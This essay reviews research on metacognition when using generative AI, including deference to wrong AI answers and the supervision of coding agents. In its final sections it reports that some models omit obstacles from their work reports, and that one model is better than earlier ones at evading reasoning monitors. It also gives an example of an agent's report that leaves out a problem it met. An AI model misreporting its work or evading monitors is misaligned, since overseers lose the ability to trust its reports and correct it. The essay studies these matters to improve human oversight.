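Some later descriptions go beyond these results. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as evidence that "frequent use" of AI can foster metacognitive laziness and that offloading metacognition can reduce motivation. But the students who used ChatGPT did so for only one revision, and their motivation didn't reliably differ from that of the other students.

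In a 2026 blog post, *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, Carrigan defends the concept but criticises the experiment. The worry is that students who take every difficulty to an AI may gradually lose the ability to tolerate difficulty and respond to it. Carrigan argues that researchers can't study such a change with a single task of their own design that has no real stakes for the students. This is a fair objection to any claim about habits, and answering it would take a study lasting months or years.

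The term "metacognitive laziness" has also become more specific. A team from two Hong Kong universities and Monash University uses it to mean students' tendency to delegate goal setting, comprehension monitoring and reflective evaluation to AI, according to *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence*, a research news notice from AlphaGalileo. Researchers could search chat logs for requests that hand over these tasks, though a student who asks for feedback on a draft may be showing good judgement rather than laziness.

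### Consultants with and without ChatGPT

At work, an assistant may leave people with more time and energy for the tasks they keep. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, an experiment at a technology consulting firm in China in August 2023. They randomly gave half of 250 employees a ChatGPT account for about a week. Supervisors who didn't know about the experiment then rated how creative each employee had been that week. Two outside raters also scored each employee's written suggestions on how to protect privacy at work.

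At the end of the week, employees reported how often they had used metacognitive strategies, such as keeping track of how well their approach was working. They also rated their "cognitive job resources", which include useful information, chances to take a mental break and freedom to switch between complex and simple tasks. Among employees who reported using strategies often, those with ChatGPT rated these resources about one point higher on a five-point scale than those without it. Among employees who reported using strategies less often, the difference was 0.26 points and could have been due to chance.

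Sun and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT improved creativity by providing these resources, especially for people who used metacognitive strategies. MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, goes further in its summary, saying that employees with ChatGPT got higher creativity ratings "only if" they used these strategies a lot.

The ratings themselves don't support so strong a claim. The statistical model divides ChatGPT's effect on creativity into a part that works through job resources and a remainder. For each extra point on the strategies scale, ChatGPT brought 0.62 points more in resources, and each point of resources went with 0.23 points more in supervisor-rated creativity. The remainder changed by −0.17. Combining them gives the total extra benefit for people who used more strategies:

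(0.62 × 0.23) − 0.17 = −0.03

The same calculation for the outside raters' scores gives a different result.

| | Creativity (supervisors) | Novelty (outside raters) | Usefulness (outside raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without ChatGPT | 3.05 | 2.78 | 2.87 |
| Average with ChatGPT | 4.14 | 3.11 | 3.15 |
| Extra benefit per point on the strategies scale | −0.03 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Supervisors' ratings rose by about as much for people who reported few strategies as for people who reported many. People who reported more strategies benefited more on the written answers, but partly because, among employees without ChatGPT, those who reported more strategies wrote less novel and less useful answers. The theory doesn't explain this. The results without statistical controls, in the supplement to *How and For Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, show the same pattern.

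The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT raised creativity ratings over one week, but weaker evidence that metacognitive strategies determined who benefited. Sun and colleagues didn't preregister the study. Employees also described their strategies after the week ended, so those who had done well with ChatGPT may have judged their approach more favourably. Training a random half of employees in these strategies before giving everyone an assistant would be a better test.

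### Work that is worth practising

If Maya hands over the layout of her report, she has more attention for the contracts and loses no skill she needs. *Designing Against Deskilling* argues that offloading isn't harmful in itself, and that it can free mental capacity and even help people remember new material. Offloading does harm when people hand over the work that would have built a skill they need. The Turkish students whose exam grades fell had mostly asked GPT Base for the solutions they were meant to practise working out.

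People also have to use the mental capacity that offloading frees. Yan and colleagues accept that offloading can free working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. They cite a study in which students researched a scientific controversy with either ChatGPT or a search engine. Those with ChatGPT reported lower cognitive load, but their arguments were weaker. Yan and colleagues worry that researchers often measure how well students do with AI and call it learning. In one experiment they describe, AI help improved the feedback students gave each other, but the improvement shrank once the help was gone.

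Experts can lose skills as well. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a study of experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After months of working with AI, they found fewer adenomas (precancerous growths) when they worked without it.

Losing a skill may not matter if the tool is reliable and always available, and few people regret doing less long division. But anyone responsible for checking an assistant's work needs enough skill to recognise a mistake. Lee and colleagues recall an old argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automating routine work leaves people to handle the exceptions without the practice that would prepare them. If the assistant handles Maya's 35 ordinary contracts and leaves her the five strange ones, she will have to judge what is strange without having read many ordinary ones.

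She could let the assistant list the dates in all forty contracts but summarise the first ten herself. Summarising those ten would take her 12 minutes more per contract and use up two of the eight hours she expected to save.

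## Deciding when to check, withhold judgement, redirect or stop

Maya summarises ten contracts herself and leaves the other thirty to the assistant. The assistant's first summary gives the notice period for ending the contract as 60 days. She could put that figure in her report, look it up in the contract, leave the entry blank, ask the assistant again, or stop using the assistant and read the contract herself. The best choice depends on how likely the figure is to be right, how serious a mistake would be and how much work each option takes.

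### The confidence criterion

Psychologists first studied this kind of choice in memory research. A witness who half remembers the colour of a car can name a colour or say "I don't know". In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) propose that such a witness judges how likely the remembered colour is to be right (monitoring), then reports it only if that confidence passes a threshold (control).

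People who were free to withhold answers gave substantially more accurate reports than people who had to answer everything, but they generally reported fewer correct facts. Koriat and Goldsmith found that both effects depended on how much people stood to gain from accuracy and on how well they monitored themselves. Someone whose confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones will withhold both equally often, and so lose information without becoming more accurate.

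The best place for the criterion depends on the stakes. If a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L and withholding changes nothing, answering pays when

confidence > L / (G + L)

If a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the criterion is 50%. If a wrong notice period would do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, it is 90%. If wrong answers do no harm, any guess is worth making, as in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for errors.

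Maya can also give a vaguer answer, such as "between one and three months". Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the framework to this choice. Their preliminary results suggested that people weigh accuracy against informativeness when deciding how precise to be.

On complex problems, people tend to be less confident in the answers that took them longer. This suggests that their criterion for stopping changes as they work, since with a fixed one they would stop at about the same confidence however long they took. *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014), by the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman, explains the pattern by proposing that the criterion drops as people invest more time. *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, by Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov, later applied the model to real web searches, which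 are closer to working with an assistant.

Maya might insist on 90% confidence at first and settle for 70% after twenty minutes of confusing replies. Lowering her standard to save time can be reasonable when little depends on the answer. But a wrong notice period would do as much harm after twenty minutes as at the start, and she could still leave the entry blank.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a wrong figure would cost Maya 60 minutes to put right later, and a two-minute check catches 60% of errors. On average, each check saves

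error rate × 0.6 × 60 minutes

At an error rate of 5%, the check saves 1.8 minutes on average but takes 2, so she should skip it. At 10%, it saves 3.6 minutes and is worth doing. She breaks even at 5.6%, so she can act without checking when her confidence is above about 94%.

So it is sometimes reasonable to leave an AI answer unchecked, and checking everything would waste Maya's time on the most reliable answers. But whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. If the same error made the company miss a deadline and lose 60 hours of work, the check would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.1%. A check that misses most errors needs a much higher error rate to be worthwhile. In the original example, one that catches only 20% of errors wouldn't save time overall until one answer in six was wrong.

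Maya would do better still if she could tell which answers to doubt. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 80 have a 1% chance of being wrong and 20 have a 21% chance. The average is still 5%, so checking all of them takes 200 minutes and saves 180. Checking only the 20 doubtful ones takes 40 minutes and saves about 150. This benefit depends on good resolution, and surface cues such as length and polish are a poor substitute for it.

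She also has to estimate the error rate, and a short run of good answers is weaker evidence than she might think. If one answer in ten is wrong, she still has a 12% chance of seeing 20 right answers in a row. She would then have good reason to feel confident, and would stop doing worthwhile checks.

### Five experiments on saying "I don't know"

An AI assistant can almost always supply an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having an answer available makes people less willing to withhold judgement. Their five experiments, published in July 2026, had 3,132 participants in total. Each participant was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them.

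The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In Study 1a, people could send each question directly to the model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies showed its stored answers from Study 1a.

| | People | Withheld without AI | Withheld with AI |
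|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b, with stored answers | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2, unpaid | 812 in Study 2 | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, paid for accuracy | | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 843 in Study 3 | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, paid, with reminders | | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, unpaid, AI answer always shown | 853 in Study 4 | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, paid, AI answer always shown | | 39% | 7% |

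In Study 2, people also rated their confidence after each question. Unpaid participants without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 and got 28% of questions right, while those with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. Having to rate their confidence may have encouraged people to guess, which would explain why the group without AI withheld so few answers in this study.

The unpaid results show how strongly the AI answers influenced people, but they don't show that answering was a bad decision. The paid groups are a better test of that, because the unpaid participants lost nothing by answering wrongly. Their only reason to withhold an answer was honesty about what they knew.

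### What payment changed

Paid participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for withholding. They could therefore expect to gain from answering only when they were more than 50% confident.

The published accuracy figures are shares of all six questions, including those people declined to answer. The share of wrong answers is therefore whatever remains after subtracting the right answers and the withheld ones. For the paid groups in Study 2, this gives:

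| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 21.1% | 1.8% |
| Right | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Wrong | 45.5% | 80.9% |
| Average payoff per question | −1.2 cents | −6.4 cents |

Both groups would have done better to withhold every answer and finish with zero. Paid groups in Studies 3 and 4 also finished below zero, losing less than a cent per question without AI and more than 6 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people withhold more, and that AI would weaken this effect. Their data didn't support the second prediction. In Study 2, payment had no reliable effect on withholding with or without AI. When Study 3 reminded people of the payments at every question, withholding rose by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, a difference well within what chance could produce.

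Payment did consistently raise the share of questions that people with AI answered correctly, from 10% to 17% in Study 2, from 11% to 16% in Study 3 and from 7% to 14% in Study 4. In Studies 2 and 3, this may be partly because they consulted the AI less when paid. In Study 3, they consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions when paid and 5.3 when unpaid. In Study 4, they couldn't avoid the AI's answer, so they must have overridden it more often when paid. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked for answers elsewhere, as some of the paid participants may have done.

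Study 4 also shows that people don't have to ask for advice to be influenced by it. Withholding fell by about the same amount whether the answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results, or only when people requested it.

### A lower criterion or too much confidence?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a fluent answer available lowers people's criterion for responding, so they answer when they would otherwise have withheld. The confidence ratings fit at least as well with the explanation that the AI's answers distorted people's monitoring of their accuracy, and the criterion may not have moved at all. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 had an average confidence of 73.5. If that is read as a percentage chance of being correct, they could expect to earn 4.7 cents per question by answering. Answering was therefore the right decision given what they believed, but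 they lost money because the belief was wrong.

The paid group without AI shows a problem with the criterion more clearly. Its average confidence was 37.7, but it answered 79% of the questions. Even if people had reported zero confidence on every question they left unanswered, their confidence on the questions they answered would have averaged only about 48, just under the level at which answering pays.

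The two explanations call for different remedies. If people's criterion has dropped, reminding them of the stakes might help. If their confidence is too high, they need evidence about whether the answer is right. Comparing how often people withheld at the same level of confidence, with and without AI, would help distinguish the explanations, and Study 2 includes the ratings needed for this comparison.

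### Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a chatbot that was right about half the time, whereas the AI in the film experiments was nearly always wrong. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where people use the AI but keep reasoning for themselves.

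Participants solved seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions for each problem made the chatbot, GPT-4o, give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot, and they typed in their own final answers.

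In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they consulted on slightly more than half the problems. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and people who received more wrong answers weren't reliably less confident.

Study 3 tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after each problem whether they had got it right. This raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, and the share of right ones they followed from 88% to 92%.

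| Share of problems solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback made people better at the problems generally, including those they had to solve alone, but didn't reduce the harm from wrong advice. Scores were 12 points lower with a wrong chatbot than without one in the ordinary group, and 19 points lower in the group with payment and feedback. Because that group received both, we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered.

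In Study 2, a 30-second limit on each problem cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. It didn't reliably change how selectively people followed the chatbot, and they accepted about three-quarters of its wrong answers with or without the limit. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of problems when it was right, far more than people with unlimited time solved alone, and 12% when it was wrong.

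Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time. People who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt the wrong answer. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, were less likely to.

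Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, which probably overstates how often people surrendered. The chatbot gave the wrong answer that people already find tempting, and people working alone in Study 1 got more than half the problems wrong. Some who followed the chatbot would have given the same answer without it, and others may have thought hard and been persuaded. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares people randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot.

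They also propose a broader theory in which AI is a "System 3" alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation of earlier theories. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that AI now influences decisions as much as the other two do. Three experiments with one kind of puzzle can't establish that, but the findings about wrong answers don't depend on it.

### Is it rational to defer?

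The main objection to both sets of experiments is that the participants may have been behaving sensibly. Many had presumably used assistants that are usually right, and the ones in the experiments looked no different. Following a source that is right 19 times out of 20 is a good policy. The researchers ensured that it would fail by making the assistants unreliable without telling the participants.

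Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI advice is usually rational, so they made the advice wrong. If it had been good, nobody could have distinguished unthinking dependence from a sensible division of labour. They argue that, because the advice was bad, delegation to a reliable tool can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know".

Their reply shows that deferring didn't help these participants, but it doesn't show that deferring was unreasonable. Whether a decision is reasonable depends on what the person could know at the time, and participants didn't know that the advice was wrong. Answering would have looked profitable to them as long as they thought the AI was right more than half the time.

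With a stronger model, that would have been true even of these questions. The paper prints GPT-5.5's answers from July 2026, and five of the six are acceptable under the researchers' scoring rules. Copying them would have earned a paid participant 40 cents, while paid participants without AI in Study 2 lost an average of 7 cents over the six questions.

The payment results are better evidence that the participants were at fault. The paid and unpaid groups received the same advice, but people with money at stake gave more correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it. That is plausible if the paid participants relied on what they already knew, but less so if they looked up the answers.

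Shaw and Nave also grant that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be optimal when the AI is statistically better than the person. They expected feedback to weaken deference if people were deferring because they thought the AI was accurate. Feedback and payment together did weaken it, but people still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Belief in the AI's accuracy may therefore not fully explain the deference. However, each person had the chatbot for only six problems, and it was wrong on about three of them, so people had little time to learn how unreliable it was.

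Their own figures also support the objection. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of problems when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, while people alone solved 45.8%. At those rates, people with the chatbot do better on average than people alone as long as it is right more than 36% of the time. It was right about half the time in the experiment, so access helped overall. If it were right 95% of the time and people treated its answers the same way, they would solve 69% of problems, while someone who copied every answer would solve 95%.

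An assistant that is accurate on average can still make serious mistakes. If Maya's assistant gets 95% of notice periods right, deferring to it may be the best policy for routine contracts, but it is a bad one for the contract that would cost the company most to get wrong, especially since checking takes two minutes. Neither set of experiments tested whether people treat these cases differently. A good test would tell people how reliable the assistant is or let them learn it over many questions, vary how serious the errors are, and measure whether people check more when an error would do more harm. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether withholding judgement would fall as far with an AI that is usually right.

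### Stopping too early

Besides deciding what to do with a single answer, Maya can ask for another. She can go wrong by stopping when another prompt would help, or by continuing when it wouldn't.

Aalto University said that people solving law-school problems rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, although the chat logs averaged more than two. A single prompt is often enough. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 US college students, along with each student's goal and account of how the conversation went. Students sent at least one follow-up in 61.5% of the conversations. They reported failure in 30% of these, compared with 12% of the single-prompt conversations.

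These figures can't show how often students stopped too early, because they include only failures that students noticed. If a student was satisfied with a wrong answer, the conversation counts as a success. The students also chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rates may not match those in their ordinary use.

A follow-up, like any other check, is worth sending if it could reveal or repair a problem with reasonable effort. Typing "are you sure?" takes seconds but may not reveal much. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), a review of research on failed conversations, suggests that models may rely too heavily on what they have already said. Asking the assistant to quote the notice clause would give Maya something to compare with the contract.

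### Persisting too long

The failed conversations that Ojewale and colleagues collected averaged 6.1 prompts from the student, compared with 3.1 in the successful ones. Extra prompts probably didn't cause most of the failures, since people keep prompting when a task is hard or the first answer is poor. But a long exchange suggests that something may be wrong. One student gave up after a long coding session because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting".

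Psychologists have studied how people find answers more than how they decide to give up. Ackerman (2026), in *Its Time to Opt Out*, tries to explain that decision with a model of three stopping rules. People stop when they are confident enough in an answer, when they run out of the time they are willing to spend, or when their confidence falls below a separate threshold for opting out. Quitting early on a problem they are unlikely to solve leaves more time for problems they can solve.

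Maya can estimate when she should opt out. Suppose she could write a difficult summary herself in 30 minutes, and each new prompt takes 4 minutes to write and assess. Another prompt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 4 / 30, or about 13%. At the start, she thinks there is an even chance that this conversation can produce a usable summary. If it can, each prompt has a 40% chance of getting one.

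| Failed prompts so far | Chance that the conversation can still work | Chance that the next prompt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 15% |
| 2 | 26% | 11% |
| 3 | 18% | 7% |

She should try again after one failure and stop after two. The time she has already spent isn't part of the calculation, although it may well make her reluctant to stop. If her criterion for accepting a summary is also dropping, she may eventually accept one she would have rejected at the beginning.

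Besides sending another prompt or doing the job by hand, Maya can change the task, use a different tool or open a new chat. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe this kind of flexibility. There is growing evidence that opening a new chat helps.

### When to start again

Part of the difficulty is that models, according to research reviewed in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, adopt wrong interpretations of vague requests early in long conversations and then have trouble recovering. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), an analysis of real coding conversations, found that those that began badly seldom improved, and that users often left abruptly after repeated failures. Hard problems may partly explain this pattern, since they would make conversations both start and end badly.

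Controlled tests deal with this by keeping the difficulty constant. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used 100-turn conversations in which models tracked changing information, with an exact answer at every turn. The models' accuracy collapsed within about twenty turns when they worked from the full conversation, but held up when they were given a verified summary of the current state instead.

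Models can also become less accurate when users change their minds partway through a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to roughly 30% from single-turn accuracy, so a model that solved 60% of tasks when given the whole request at once might solve 42%. This matters for anyone who works out what they want by reading drafts, as Maya did with her email.

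These results support starting a new chat with a short statement of the goal, the requirements and the facts established so far. But the summary that preserved accuracy came from a program that had computed the correct state. If Maya asks the assistant to summarise a confused conversation and pastes the result into a new chat, she may carry over the original misunderstanding. She should write the summary herself or at least check it, which also makes her decide what she now wants.

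Some users have developed similar habits on their own. Software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described starting a new chat when the AI went off track and keeping each chat to one problem. They also edited the AI's plans before it wrote any code and had it work in small steps that they could test. These are the students' own accounts, so they don't show how much the habits improved the work. But small steps give a person more chances to notice a mistake and leave less work to discard when they stop. Both advantages shrink when an agent works for an hour before anyone looks at the result.

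## Supervising an assistant that works alone for long stretches

In her review, Maya finds eleven contracts that renew automatically unless the company gives notice in time. She asks Tom, a developer, for a program that will email the person responsible for each contract 30 days before the deadline. Tom gives the job to a coding agent, an assistant that can read and edit files, run commands and test its own code without waiting for him to reply. It works for 90 minutes, takes 400 recorded actions, changes nine files and sends him a one-page report.

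### Goals, samples and interruptions

If Tom had built the program in a chat, he would have read each piece of code as it arrived and could have corrected a misunderstanding within minutes. The agent can keep building on a misunderstanding for an hour. For example, some of the contracts count notice in working days and others in calendar days. If Tom doesn't mention this, the agent may count them all the same way in every file that uses a date.

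Planning therefore means setting goals and limits in advance. Tom has to forbid the agent from changing the live database or sending real emails during testing, and tell it when to stop and ask. The agent does most of the work of breaking the task into steps, but Tom still has to define success. He could ask Maya to work out the correct deadlines for five contracts beforehand, then compare the agent's results with hers.

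Tom has to monitor the assistant by sampling its actions, because reading all 400 might take as long as writing the program. If four of them contain a serious mistake and he reads 20 at random, he has only a 19% chance of seeing any of the four. He will do better if he concentrates on the code that calculates deadlines and on anything that deletes data or sends messages, and ignores the layout of the email. To choose well, he has to know where mistakes would do the most harm and which parts of the code he can judge.

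Controlling the agent becomes a matter of deciding when to interrupt it. If Tom stops it every few minutes, he gives up most of the time he hoped to save, but if he waits until the end, he may have to throw away all its work. It helps to consider which actions he could undo. The agent can edit files freely because he can restore earlier versions, but he can't take back an email to a supplier.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, lists several points at which a person can step in, from setting the goal and approving the plan to inspecting the result. The review argues that an agent that does something irreversible before asking is only notifying the person. It also recommends measuring whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, since an approval button doesn't show that anyone is supervising.

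### Approving the plan

Many agents write a plan before they start, and a user can read a six-step plan in a minute. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) relied heavily on such plans, even when reviewing finished work. They assumed that the agent had done what the plan described, and judged the code partly by how good the plan looked. They also relied on tests, and one developer thought that good enough tests could remove the need to review the code.

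Tom can check an agent's plan instead of its work only if the agent follows the plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tested whether programming agents follow the plans they are given and found that they do so to varying degrees. The agents fixed more software problems when they followed the plan, so plans are useful to them, but Tom can't treat one as a record of what happened.

A supervisor also has to notice when the plan itself is wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making people think about a plan before they accept the result. These cognitive forcing functions require people to answer a question or complete a step before they can continue. In July and August 2025, the researchers assigned 214 people in the UK and the US to four groups and had them review plans and drafts from GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained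 a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

| Group | People | Step before the final judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose at least one step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

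The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often, and the difference between them was too large to attribute to chance. But neither group differed reliably from the control group. The comparison therefore suggests that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but it does not show that either works better than a "Proceed" button.

The effect on trust is also uncertain. Before and after the questions, people rated how ready the work was, and Ghosh and colleagues treated a change in either direction as a sign that someone had reconsidered their trust. The assumptions group changed its ratings more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer reliable after the researchers adjusted for variation between individuals and tasks.

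The groups didn't differ reliably in how much critical thinking people felt they had done, or in overall workload. People found the two questions together more helpful than either alone, but the combination didn't reliably reduce overreliance.

A further analysis, which adjusted for individuals and tasks, complicates the main result. The assumptions group had the highest unadjusted accuracy of the four groups, but after adjustment its odds of an accurate judgement were less than half those of the control group. The adjusted analysis also made the tasks with planted errors look easier, although people had done worse on them. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally swapped accurate and inaccurate judgements, in which case the assumptions question did beat the "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two orderings as consistent, so a slip is plausible, but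 someone would have to rerun the analysis to check.

Tom's situation also differs from that of the participants, who saw the plan together with a finished draft that always matched it. Tom approves his plan before there is any code, and the agent may depart from it. The assumptions question could still help him. If step three is "calculate the notice deadline", asking what that step assumes might remind him that some contracts count working days.

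### What the final report leaves out

Suppose the agent needs a list of public holidays to count working days, but the file is missing. It counts every weekday as a working day and carries on. Its report lists the nine changed files and 60 passed tests but doesn't mention holidays.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model can therefore behave better in some respects while its reports become less complete. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions, but people who use the models through other products may not have those instructions.

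A clean report should reassure Tom more if his agent usually mentions the problems it runs into. Suppose the agent hits a serious obstacle in one run out of five. If it mentions 70% of these obstacles, there is still a 7% chance that a run with a clean report had one. If it mentions only 40%, the chance is 13%. Tom probably doesn't know how often his own agent hits serious obstacles or how often it mentions them.

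Even an honest report can omit a mistake that the agent didn't recognise. If the agent misunderstood how to count a contract's notice period, it will list the deadline calculation as finished. The passed tests add little evidence if the agent wrote them, because they may contain the same misunderstanding. Maya's five deadlines are better evidence, since she worked them out from the contracts. Tom can also search the record for failed commands and missing files and compare what he finds with the report.

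### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, mentioned earlier, comes from the 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automated the work they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. Operators who were out of practice then had to control the plant by hand when the job was hardest, and they might not know how the problem had developed.

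Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job well. If the controller makes decisions faster than the operator can follow, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People's attention also fades within about half an hour when they watch a display on which little happens.

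Much of this applies to Tom. If he stops writing code, he may gradually get worse at judging it. The bugs that reach him will tend to be ones the agent couldn't fix, in files he has never read. He can't follow 400 actions as they happen, so he ends up judging whether the result looks acceptable.

But Tom can usually stop the agent, restore yesterday's files and think about the problem overnight, whereas a chemical plant keeps running while its operator tries to understand it. Tom loses this advantage if the agent has already deleted live data or emailed the suppliers. His attention also fails because the agent's record gives him far too much to look at, while the operator's failed because there was too little.

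Taking over is also different for Tom. When a plant's controller failed, the operator had to run the plant by hand, but Tom can describe the fault and ask the agent, or another one, to repair it. He may hardly ever need to write the code himself, so he most needs to keep the ability to recognise and explain what is wrong. Whether people can keep that ability without writing much code is an open question.

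Plant operators also usually knew what temperature or pressure they were aiming for. Tom may not know exactly what he wants until he sees the program, so when the result looks odd, he has to work out whether the agent made a mistake or his instructions were incomplete.

### The case that agents leave users without the means to supervise them

Software companies often expect their users to do the supervising. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that present agent designs don't equip people for this and make them worse at it over time. (Avijit Ghosh, one of the three, is not the Ghosh who led the experiment on plans.)

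They argue that agents need supervision while they run, because agents can do harmful or irreversible things, and because nobody can test in advance every sequence of actions that an open-ended request might lead to. Companies therefore tell users to review the work. But users are also trying to get their own jobs done, and they have to approve one request after another while following a fast, technical record. Many stop reading what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

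Mitchell and colleagues add Bainbridge's point that people lose skills they don't practise, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Some current products give users ways to supervise an assistant, so the claim that users lack them is too strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an agent that can ask questions while it continues working, waits for the user before consequential decisions and accepts new instructions partway through a task. Tom also has tests, a log and earlier versions of every file. These features give him something to work with, but they don't show that he will catch more mistakes, and a company's description of its own product doesn't test whether he will.

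The evidence that supervising an assistant makes people worse at supervising is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of AI use in general, developers' accounts of their own experience, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, not people who supervised an agent. The endoscopists who found fewer growths after months with AI are more relevant because their skill had declined, but that could be because they did less unaided work rather than because they were supervising.

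To test this directly, researchers could measure how many planted bugs developers find, then have one group only supervise agents for six months while another also writes code by hand for a few hours a week, and measure both groups again. If only the first group got worse, that much coding might be enough to prevent the decline.

Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a hypothesis. It would occur only if companies treated approvals as evidence of good work without checking them against anything else.

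They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent proposes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But fast change could also help the people supervising. If next year's agent makes half as many mistakes, Tom has fewer to catch, though he also gets less practice at catching them.

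### Can automated checks do the supervising?

The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that software should do most of this monitoring instead of people. Software can run thousands of tests, stop an agent from reaching the live database and compare the final report with the log, all without getting tired. A second model can read all 400 actions and pass the suspicious ones to a person.

This could make Tom's sampling far more effective. Suppose a checker flags 40 of the 400 actions, including three of the four serious mistakes. If he reads 20 of the flagged actions at random, he has an 88% chance of seeing at least one serious mistake, compared with 19% if he picks 20 from all 400.

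Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this reply. They recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, along with strict limits on what an agent may do without permission. They doubt better tools would be enough, because tools don't give people expertise they lack or stop them getting tired during a long session of approvals.

A more serious problem is that the checker may miss the same things as the agent. If it also treats notice periods as calendar days, it won't flag the deadline code, and the other 39 or 40 flags may persuade Tom that the check was thorough. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that a person would be a more independent check. An agent might also evade a checker that reads the agent's reasoning. In some tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was better than earlier models at evading monitors of this kind.

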